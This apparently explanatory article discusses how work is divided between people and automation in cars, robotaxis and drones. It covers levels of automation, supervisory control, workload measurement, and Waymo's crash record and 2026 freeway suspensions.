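# Automation as Assistant, Peer or Replacement: Dividing the Work Between People and Autonomous Vehicles

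## The roles people hold in automated vehicles

An automated vehicle is a car, drone, ship or other craft in which software does some or all of the work of a driver or pilot. Nearly all of these vehicles still need people. Somebody picks the destination, and somebody may have to watch the road or take over when the software reaches its limits. A driverless taxi may send a request for help to an employee in an office miles away. Role allocation, or function allocation, is the engineering term for deciding which tasks a person does, which the automation does, and which they do together. Research on the subject began with American air traffic control around 1950, extended to undersea robots in the 1970s, and now covers drones and robotaxis. Its terms come from all of these fields and are not always consistent.

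### One blocked street

A delivery van comes to a narrow street where a truck stands unloading. The only way round leads across a private driveway.

A person driving the van sees the truck, guesses how long it will stay, decides whether it is acceptable to use the driveway, and steers. Automation can still help as an assistant, for example by sounding an alarm when the rear corner gets close to a wall, but the driver remains responsible for the driving and the decisions.

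Under supervisory control, the van drives itself while a person sets its goals, watches it carry them out and steps in when needed. At the blocked street, the supervisor notices that the van has stopped, works out why, and either takes the wheel or gives it another route. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has published a fuller list of what supervisors do, in which monitoring is only one of five activities. Supervisors also plan the automatic operation, program it, diagnose faults and intervene, and learn from what happened.

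The third possibility is remote assistance, in which a distant person answers a driverless vehicle's questions or suggests a path without steering it. *Fleet response* (2024), the American robotaxi company Waymo's account of its remote staff, describes almost exactly this street. Waymo's cars do not normally cross private driveways, but the remote helper gives the car guidance that lets it make room for the truck. Helpers see live camera feeds and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. In most exchanges, the helper answers a question from the car, such as which lane a set of cones closes. In harder cases, the helper draws a path, which the car's software checks against its own sensor data, and the car may stay where it is. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated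 driving, uses a separate term, remote driving, for when a distant person steers or brakes in real time. Many engineers call this teleoperation.

That distinction matters when a car stops in the wrong place. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a robotaxi that stopped sideways across a road in Austin while attempting a U-turn near the scene of a mass shooting, blocking an ambulance. Waymo's remote assistants respond to specific requests from the car and do not directly control it. The Spokesman-Review also reported that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stood longer than usual at dead traffic lights while a "concentrated spike" of requests reached the remote staff.

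A peer, or teammate, is automation that has its own tasks, can start them unasked, and coordinates with the person. For example, a courier might ride in an automated van to carry parcels. The van's software estimates a ten-minute delay, brings two later deliveries forward and notifies the courier. The courier replies that the parcel for this street is light enough to carry from the corner, and the software revises the plan. The courier and van form a human-autonomy team because they work towards a common goal and depend on each other, though neither directs every step of the other's work.

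### What people and machines each do better

The oldest method for choosing among such arrangements is to ask who is better at what. Fitts (1951), in *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, edited an 84-page report by ten researchers, most of whom readers have since forgotten. It contains eleven statements that engineers still call Fitts's list. Six favour people, who in the report's judgement surpass machines at:

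- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively, from cases to a rule
- exercising judgement

Machines are better at the other five. They respond quickly to control signals and apply great force smoothly, repeat routine tasks without tiring, store information briefly and then erase it completely, reason deductively (including calculation), and do many things at once.

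Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. On the blocked street, the van would hold its lane and keep its distance, and a person would decide about the driveway. But the list came with more caution than many readers have applied to it, including caveats that the future abilities of machines could not be foreseen and that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter. This caution was sensible, because in 1951 nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, and cars now ordinarily recognise pedestrians using rules learned from examples. The form of the comparison has held up better than its entries, though critics object that it treats person and machine as rivals when they ought to complement each other.

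A more recent version sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they need. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, presented it at a workshop on drones recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). Her scale runs from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise. Given good sensors, skills such as holding a heading are fairly easy to automate. Tasks become harder to automate at each step, and expert judgement under high uncertainty is the hardest. Unlike Fitts's list, the scale explains why the same vehicle might need no help for an hour and then a good deal of it.

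### Levels of automation, and sharing versus trading

Fitts's rule assigns each task to either a person or a machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) instead proposed ten levels of automation, where a level describes how much of a task the machine does without a person. Sheridan and Verplank, two MIT engineers, were studying remotely controlled submersibles with mechanical arms, which could not be fully automated and were slow and clumsy to operate manually.

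At level 1 the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer works out the options, and at level 3 it also suggests one. At level 4 it selects an action, which the person may or may not take. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job. At level 7 it always reports what it did to the person, at level 8 it reports on request, and at level 9 it reports only if its program selects the event for reporting. At level 10 the program also determines whether to do the job.

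The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale because it changes the consequences of a moment's inattention. If the van proposes to cross the driveway while its supervisor is looking elsewhere, it waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Designers call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception.

According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale to counter a popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to pick, though the original report had never set out to provide it.

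The same research produced a second distinction, between shared and traded control. In shared control, the person and the automation do the same task at the same time, while in traded control they do it at different times, handing it back and forth. When control is shared, the computer can relieve the person by making the work easier, or extend the person's performance beyond its usual limits. In traded control, it can stand by as a backup or replace the person.

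A system that T. L. Brooks was building at the MIT laboratory is an example of trading. An operator guided a mechanical arm to a nut on a bolt and recorded the position. The computer then gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the resisting force exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, returned and turned it again. Otherwise, the program ended and control went back to the operator. The operator could also take control at any time by pulling on the control stick.

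In cars, the usual form of sharing is haptic shared control, in which the automation pushes on the wheel or pedal and the driver feels the force and can override it. A single car can combine sharing with trading, in which the driver and the automation take turns. With haptic steering and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, the driver shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed. A warning light does not count as sharing, because only the driver acts on it. The stabilising computers in some fighter aircraft don't count either, because although they act at the same time as the pilot, they do a task no pilot could do alone.

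### Four stages in place of one scale

A single level still hides a good deal. A van may have superb sensors and no authority to act on them, or it may act on its own while a person does the looking. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages and gave each its own level:

1. acquiring information
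2. analysing it
3. deciding what to do
4. carrying out the decision

The Waymo car on the blocked street is highly automated at the first stage, sensing, and at the last, action, where no person touches the controls. A person helps at the stages in between, by interpreting the cones or proposing a path. A collision alarm is highly automated in sensing and analysis but does not automate action.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also proposed a way to choose how much to automate each stage. The designer picks a level for each stage, then considers how it will affect the operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. Next, the designer considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision. A designer might therefore fully automate data gathering but not weapon release.

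A drone experiment shows that the benefit of automation can depend on which stage of a task it takes over. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, asked five experienced military operators to monitor the health of five simulated aircraft. At first the operators compared each reading with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time, and needed about five minutes per aircraft. The researchers then put all the aircraft on one display and had the software mark each reading as intact, a warning or a fault. The time fell to two minutes, and operators spotted most faults within about five seconds. Finding the source of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average, got no quicker, because the software had taken over part of the analysis but not the diagnosis. Since the same five people worked through both versions, practice may account for some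 of the gain in speed, but it does not easily explain why monitoring improved and diagnosis did not.

Porat and colleagues divided the work another way in their drone simulations, into three nested loops: keeping the aircraft in stable flight, navigating it, and managing the mission and its cameras. A person who must work in the innermost loop has little attention left for anything else. Automating the inner loops makes the pilot more like a mission manager.

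### Driving levels 0 to 5

Most readers will know levels of automation from cars. SAE International's scale has six levels, based on who steers, controls the speed, watches the road, and deals with a failure.

| Level | What the automation does while engaged | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest and watch throughout |
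| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and the system throughout, and step in at once |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Be ready to take over |
| 4, high automation | Does all the driving and handles its own failures, within set conditions | No driving duty |
| 5, full automation | The same, on any road a human driver could manage | No driving duty |

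Up to Level 2, the person must watch the road, even with both hands off the wheel. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must respond when the car signals them to take over, and must notice an obvious breakdown. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls to the left, the person should take over without waiting for a signal, but they aren't expected to notice a less obvious fault, such as missing glass in a side mirror. At Level 4, the occupant is a passenger, even in the driver's seat. The car may prompt the passenger to drive, but if they don't respond, it brings itself to a safe stop, which a Level 3 car need not be able to do.

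The "set conditions" can be very narrow. One example SAE International gives is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. It could still qualify as Level 4, so a higher number does not mean a more capable vehicle. Cummings told the National Academies workshop that when her engineering students hear that a level five exists, they want to design to it, although a single mission normally mixes several levels.

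The scale also describes the role a designer expects a person to play, which may differ from what the person does. Someone who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. The level also doesn't measure how many people support the vehicle remotely. A robotaxi that requests remote assistance every few miles and one that never does can both be Level 4, because remote assistance doesn't include driving. By October 2025, the International Organization for Standardization had marked its technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, for revision.

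### Measuring what the person knows and how hard the work is

Whether a person can fill any of these roles depends largely on two things that researchers try to measure. One is situation awareness, which means noticing what matters in a situation, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. At the blocked street, a supervisor might notice the truck's open rear doors, understand that the crew is unloading, and expect someone to step out from behind the truck. A person can also notice the doors without understanding what they mean or expecting anyone to step out.

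The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where the nearest cyclist was and what the van was about to do. The score is the share of answers that match the simulation's record. The freeze interrupts the task, and the driver has to answer from memory, so a driver who would have found the cyclist with one glance gets no credit for it. Another method, the Situation-Present Assessment Method, leaves the displays running and measures how fast the person answers, but its questions hint at where to look. Eye tracking records where people look without interrupting the task, but it doesn't show what they understood.

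Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Researchers most often measure it by asking people about it. The NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from the 1980s, has people rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also go through all fifteen possible pairs of these aspects and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. Each aspect's rating *r* gets a weight *w* equal to the number of times the person picked that aspect, and the overall score is the sum of *w* × *r* divided by 15. Other researchers add a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and treat a drop in performance on it as a sign that the first task has used up the person's spare capacity. Heart rate and pupil size can be measured continuously, but they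 are only indirect measures of workload.

Studies of drone operators often measure workload by utilisation, the share of a session the operator spends on tasks other than monitoring. Utilisation is easy to compute from a log, but it can mislead because someone who watches a quiet screen for three hours has a utilisation near zero and may still finish exhausted. Low workload also doesn't guarantee good awareness. A person with little to do can stop following the task and be slow to resume it, which researchers call being out of the loop.

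Designers who agree on all these terms still disagree about what role a person should have when the van reaches the blocked street. Some would remove the operator and improve the software until the van needs no driver or supervisor. Others would keep a supervisor who can step in. A third group would build the automation as an assistant to someone who keeps the controls, or as a peer with its own tasks.

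## The case for removing the operator

Engineers who want to remove the operator argue that automation leaves people the job they do worst, which is to watch software that drives well most of the time and act within seconds in the rare situation it can't handle. Relying on a supervisor does no harm at the blocked street, because the van has stopped and can wait. But if a car going 65 miles an hour on a freeway relies on a human backup, its safety depends on how fast a bored person reacts. These engineers would rather build a vehicle that deals with its own failures.

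### The trouble with human-centred automation

By the mid-1990s, "human-centred automation" had become a fashionable phrase for designs that keep a person in an essential role. Sheridan (1995), who had helped devise the ten levels of automation, asked in *Human centered automation* whether the idea was an oxymoron or common sense. He observed that few people understood precisely what the phrase meant. In practice, it usually meant that a person monitored the automation, directed subsystems that were presumably less intelligent, and stepped in when something failed. But by then it was evident that people may not do these jobs well, even in a system designed around them.

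Sheridan also pointed out that designers of some fast or dangerous systems deliberately keep operators from intervening at critical moments, because human input is slow and unreliable. An airbag, for example, has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, which is too little time for the driver to approve it.

The usual argument for keeping an operator, that people do some things better than machines, has also weakened since Fitts's list. In *Automation as alien*, a later essay on air traffic control, Sheridan wrote that sensors and computers had clearly overtaken people at many of the things Fitts said people did better.

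None of this quite proves that the operator should be removed. A poor backup may still catch some failures, and removing that person helps only if the automation can cope alone. Supporters of removal can reply that engineers have less reason to solve the hard cases when they can hand them to a driver. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how well vehicles perform on real roads with nobody at the wheel.

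### Google's freeway trials

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, did not originally plan to remove the driver. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how the team changed its mind. In autumn 2012, the project lent Lexus cars to volunteers from elsewhere in Google for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers drove to the freeway and merged by hand, then settled into a single lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay attention at all times and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew they would be filmed.

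The volunteers all reported that their commute was less stressful and less tiring. One woman found she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But the volunteers did not pay attention as they had promised. One turned round and searched the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone while the car was travelling at 65 miles an hour.

Google's team considered features that would keep drivers engaged. It also looked at research on handing back control, including one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to take over safely and another in which some took up to 17. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels 480 to 760 feet in five to eight seconds, and about 1,600 feet in 17. After taking the wheel, the driver must still work out what is going on. Partly for this reason, and partly to serve people who can't drive, Google decided to develop cars that needed no human intervention.

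Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not* reproduces a blunter account from the Wall Street Journal, in which Astro Teller, the head of Google's research lab X, concluded that "humans cannot be a backup system for the computer". CleanTechnica (2017), quoting Reuters, reported that John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the company made its decision a couple of days after a tester took a nap during trials filmed in 2013. Krafcik didn't join until 2015, and the project's own account doesn't mention the nap, so it is hard to know how much it influenced the decision.

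The trials are weak evidence. Google's account does not give the number of drivers, a measure of their attention or a comparison group, and it describes no crash caused by a driver's lapse. Still, these drivers had been warned, had signed a promise and were on camera, and ordinary buyers seem unlikely to do better. Controlled experiments on inattention have since tested the same concern more fairly.

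### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about 92 million of them in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The comparison group is all human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. The main outcome is any crash that injures someone, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of fault.

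| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo cars were in about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected from human drivers at the benchmark rate over the same distance. The 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 79% to 85%, which accounts for chance but assumes the benchmark is exactly right. The estimate for serious injuries is less precise because it rests on only three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. The reduction in serious-injury crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

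The gain also varies by type of crash. Waymo cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These make up about half of the injury crashes that remain.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo records its own driving more closely than anyone records human driving. The company must report even fairly minor crashes to the federal government, while data on human drivers' crashes come mostly from police reports. Waymo therefore makes several adjustments before comparing the two sets of data.

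The benchmark for human drivers starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second figure is the fair one to compare with a Waymo car that hits somebody after 100 miles. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

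Waymo then adjusts its estimate of human drivers' injury-crash rate upward, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 75% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the rate for airbag crashes, although some of those probably go unreported too.

Finally, Waymo weights the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts usually have more crashes. Human crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

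Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in each city depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's rate is fairly steady, between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in all five places, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This difference in human rates is the main reason Waymo's reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%).

### What critics say about the comparison

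An obvious objection is that Waymo is assessing its own performance. The company replies that it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has made a partly independent check. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of individual crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage.

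Over about 50 million driverless miles, they found 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often but were rear-ended only 40% less often, which suggests that other drivers cause many of the remaining rear-end crashes.

The IIHS results were less even across cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports crash rates below those of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) noted that the San Francisco figure might simply reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

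A second objection is that robotaxis often drive without passengers, so fewer people are there to be hurt, which can artificially lower the injury rate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo concedes that this accounts for part of the benefit. But its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

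Streetsblog USA also complained that human driving is far too low a standard, because the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars with fewer safety features. Waymo answers that it wants to know how its service changes the roads as they are. It adds that nobody can work out the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study of insurance claims made a somewhat stricter comparison, using human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those cars.

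How safe robotaxis must be is partly a question of values. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says they must be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. Waymo instead cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing a slightly safer system early prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

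Reimer's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so an average over many years may not describe the car on the road today. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the record by software version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are true, but a new version could still be worse than the last.

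### The freeway suspensions of 2026

Google's team began on freeways because they looked easier than streets. According to X's history of the project, the car had to stay in its lane, hold its speed and not hit the car in front. But Waymo did not begin offering passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025, and it suspended them twice over the next year.

The first suspension came in May 2026, after cars drove into construction zones. In June, Waymo filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones, and it began gradually restoring the service in late July. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of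 it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere but continued rides on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban.

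These events are consistent with the 82% figure because they could not have affected it. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It also counts only crashes, so driving through a closure or past a stopped school bus doesn't affect the figure unless the car hits something.

Supporters of removing the operator can fairly say that the remedy worked as intended. A Level 4 car operates only within set conditions, and when the cars failed on freeways, Waymo narrowed those conditions before anyone was injured. But the fixes Waymo made after May had not solved the problem, and a regulator had to stop the service in November. Waymo is also still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. They are better prepared than the commuters of 2012, but for now Waymo is again relying on a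 human backup on freeways, where Google had given up on using one.

### Rare events, and where the argument applies

A low average crash rate is weak evidence about rare events. If some kind of accident has never happened in 271 million miles, we can be 95% confident only that it happens less than about once in 90 million miles (the upper limit on the rate is three divided by the distance driven). American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately and counts them together with serious injuries.

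Simulation can fill part of the gap. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The simulated car avoided the crash in every case when it replaced the driver who had started it, and in 82% of cases when it replaced the other driver. But because the method only replays crashes that people have had, it can't reveal new kinds of crash that software might cause.

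Shared software adds another difficulty, because the usual statistics assume that crashes are independent. That is mostly true of human drivers, but a fleet running the same program can repeat the same mistake, as the three cars near Burlingame did. A fault that appears only in unusual conditions could stay hidden for millions of miles and then affect many cars on the same day.

The evidence for removing the operator is therefore strong, but only for Waymo's Level 4 robotaxis on city streets that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), in places with little or no snow, and with remote helpers on call. It doesn't extend to the partly automated cars that people can buy, which still need an attentive driver, or to other companies' robotaxis. Cruise, a former rival, lost both of its Californian permits for driverless operation, according to a California State Assembly paper. IIHS could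 not calculate crash rates for any company except Waymo because the others don't publish their driverless mileage.

Sheridan's argument applies to drones and ships wherever events move too fast for a person to respond, but Waymo's record is not evidence about either. A robotaxi that can't interpret something can usually stop and wait for help, while an aeroplane has to keep flying until it can land.

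## The case for keeping a person as supervisor

Engineers who favour supervisory control want a person to work out what to do when a drone meets something its designers never planned for, because no designer can foresee every event. The drone has to keep flying in the meantime. There is also an ethical argument that some decisions, such as whether to release a weapon, should stay with a person however good the software becomes.

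### Plans that leave something out

Route-planning software gives each possible route a score. In a simple planner, the score might be:

cost = *a* × flying time + *b* × fuel + *c* × exposure to enemy radar

The planner scores each route with a formula and picks the one with the best score. Designers choose the formula's variables, and often the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, before the mission starts. Suppose low cloud settles over a valley that the drone is supposed to photograph. The formula doesn't include cloud, so the valley route keeps its excellent score and the drone photographs cloud instead of the valley.

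A designer could add a term for cloud, but that would fix only this problem. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) argues that planning software is "brittle" because nobody can list every relevant variable in advance, especially when the outcome depends on weather or an enemy's movements. The criteria for the best plan can also change during a mission. A commander under time pressure may prefer an adequate route now to an ideal one in ten minutes.

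Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) made a similar point thirty years earlier in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. Most engineers then believed that people were far better than computers at managing a complex process in unusual conditions. One reason was that engineers could not write equations for how the process would behave in those conditions, or quantify a good result.

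The planner cannot detect that its plan no longer fits, because it does not measure what has changed. Someone with a wider view of the situation has to notice the change and revise the plan.

The last step in this argument is weak, because a person may also fail to notice, or may notice and respond badly. Cummings discusses two airline accidents from 2009 that support opposite conclusions. After US Airways Flight 1549 left New York, birds disabled both its engines, and the captain quickly judged that landing on the Hudson River was better than trying for an airport. All 155 people aboard survived. On Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the instruments gave false readings, and the pilots crashed an aircraft that could still fly. Even the captain of Flight 1549 had help from the Airbus's flight computers, which calculate the best gliding speed after a total engine failure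 and adjust the aircraft's pitch to match.

The argument also applies less well to programs that learn from examples, because they don't need a designer to name every variable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, Cummings (2017) argues that these programs can still fail on a scene only slightly different from their training examples. Her evidence included an image classifier that was right 15.8% of the time across about 22,000 kinds of object. That figure is now badly out of date, but her general concern is harder to dismiss, because a program that does well on familiar scenes may still fail on unfamiliar ones.

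### Decisions about killing

Cummings separates technical questions about weapons, such as whether a camera image is sharp enough to identify a target, from ethical ones. In 2017 she accepted that an autonomous drone could probably hit a fixed target on a military base, since many countries already had missiles that could. But no drone could reliably determine from live video that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill nobody else.

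Better software could change that second judgement, but it could not settle whether a machine should be allowed to take a life at all. If the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier, someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths would let it decide, but someone who thinks a human being must answer for each killing would still refuse, whatever the accident statistics showed.

A more practical objection is that a person may not have time to decide. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* argues that hypersonic missiles and drone swarms are already pushing people out of moment-to-moment decisions, because a person can't assess the situation in the seconds between warning and impact. Commanders could still set limits beforehand on what a weapon may attack and where. That would keep a person in charge of the policy, but with much less control than if a person decided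 on each target.

### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

Cummings wants people to supervise some tasks more closely than others. She took the first three steps on her scale (skills, rules and knowledge) from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who described them in 1983. She added a fourth step, expertise, and also uncertainty, which generally increases from skills to expertise.

| Kind of task | What it demands | Example | Cummings's advice |
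|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Constant small corrections towards an intended state | Holding an aircraft's altitude | Automate, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rules | Recognising a situation and following the right procedure | Responding to an engine fire light | Consider automating, if the rules are well tested |
| Knowledge | Making a plan when no rule quite fits | Choosing where to land without engines | Use automation to filter and organise data |
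| Expertise | Fast judgement based on varied experience | Deciding whether to release a weapon | Leave to a person, with automation helping |

Skills suit automation because the computer can measure how far the aircraft is from where it should be and correct the error. People learn to do this almost without effort, but they struggle to concentrate on it for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and their muscles respond about half a second late. Automation can be too consistent, though. Self-driving trucks at mines follow their routes so exactly that engineers have to program in some variation to keep them from wearing ruts that human drivers can't easily cross.

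The hard part of following rules is often working out which one applies. In a cockpit, for example, the same alarm sound can signal several faults. A computer will carry out a procedure more reliably than any pilot, but it will carry out the wrong procedure just as reliably if a faulty sensor triggers it.

Knowledge becomes expertise only through practice in difficult and varied conditions. Cummings says that a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same number of hours. This is awkward for supervisory control because if automation handles all the ordinary work and most of the minor faults, it is hard to see how the next generation of supervisors will become experts.

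Uncertainty can make even a simple task hard to automate. Flying straight and steering a car are both largely skills, but an aircraft has precise instruments and few obstacles nearby, while a car has to use cameras and other sensors to avoid cyclists and pedestrians. In 2014 Cummings thought it would be extremely difficult for a driverless car to follow a traffic officer's gestures. Robotaxis have since taken over a good deal of city driving, so the boundary between human and machine work has moved. Cummings herself describes role allocation as "as much art as science", and the scheme is more useful for finding where the uncertainty lies in a job than as a permanent list of what to automate.

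There is some evidence that putting a person in charge helps. Cummings cites a simulated search mission in which an operator's coaching improved the automation's results by up to 50%. She also told the National Academies workshop about a small drone experiment in which supervisory control helped under normal conditions. But it slowed things down during a simulated accident, the kind of case a supervisor is supposed to be there for, although it did no worse than manual control.

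### The scheme on one drone mission

Suppose a commander sends a drone to find a particular truck and perhaps attack it. Keeping the aircraft stable is a skill, so the autopilot does it. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) links many crashes of Predator drones to operators who were overloaded or focused on the wrong thing.

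Planning a route around no-fly zones mostly means following rules, so software can do it, with a supervisor checking that the route makes sense. Software can also follow a fixed procedure if the radio link fails. For example, the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, can land itself.

Halfway to the destination, a storm closes the planned route, and intelligence reports suggest that the truck has moved. No rule covers both events together. The software can calculate how much fuel each alternative would need, but the supervisor has to judge whether the reports are credible and whether the mission is still worthwhile.

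Finally, when the drone's camera picks up a truck, someone has to decide whether it is the right one, who is inside and whether there are bystanders. These judgements are harder than recognising a truck, and Cummings would leave them to an expert. Under the ethical argument, a person would still decide whether to fire even if software became better than people at all of these judgements.

### The supervisor's five jobs

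Sheridan and Hennessy divide a supervisor's work into five steps, which on the truck mission might look like this:

1. **Plan.** The supervisor chooses a search area, sets intermediate goals and decides how much fuel to keep in reserve.
2. **Instruct.** The supervisor enters the plan into the computer, including when each automatic task should start and stop.
3. **Monitor.** While the drone flies the plan, the supervisor checks that it is going well and makes small adjustments, such as a change of altitude.
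4. **Intervene.** If the plan stops working, the supervisor breaks into the automatic control to start another task or to handle an emergency by hand.
5. **Learn.** After the mission, the supervisor uses the experience to plan the next one better.

These steps affect one another at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a loop that repeats at very short intervals. An intervention leads to new instructions over a somewhat longer period, and what the supervisor learns may not affect a plan until the next mission. If events move too fast for anyone to intervene, a person can still do useful work in the slower loops.

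The supervisor's trust in the automation affects how well this works. Someone who doubts the computer will spend time checking low-level functions, and may eventually find it quicker to do the job by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that this behavior depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. They wanted displays to give supervisors exactly the information they needed for a decision, warn them of possible trouble, and suggest responses.

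### Approving and vetoing

Management by consent, in which the automation waits for approval, keeps the supervisor involved. In experiments that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, people controlling up to four simulated drones performed best, knew most about the situation and trusted the automation most when it needed their consent. But each approval adds to the supervisor's work, and as the number of vehicles grows, requests can arrive faster than one person can judge them. In some experiments on scheduling the work of several drones, operators did better under management by exception, in which the automation acts unless they veto it.

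A veto is risky when the automation is wrong and the supervisor has little time to find out. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Its operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution but did not. Cummings and her co-authors see this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. The displays were also confusing and often wrong, and the operators admitted that they lacked training, so the veto was not the only problem.

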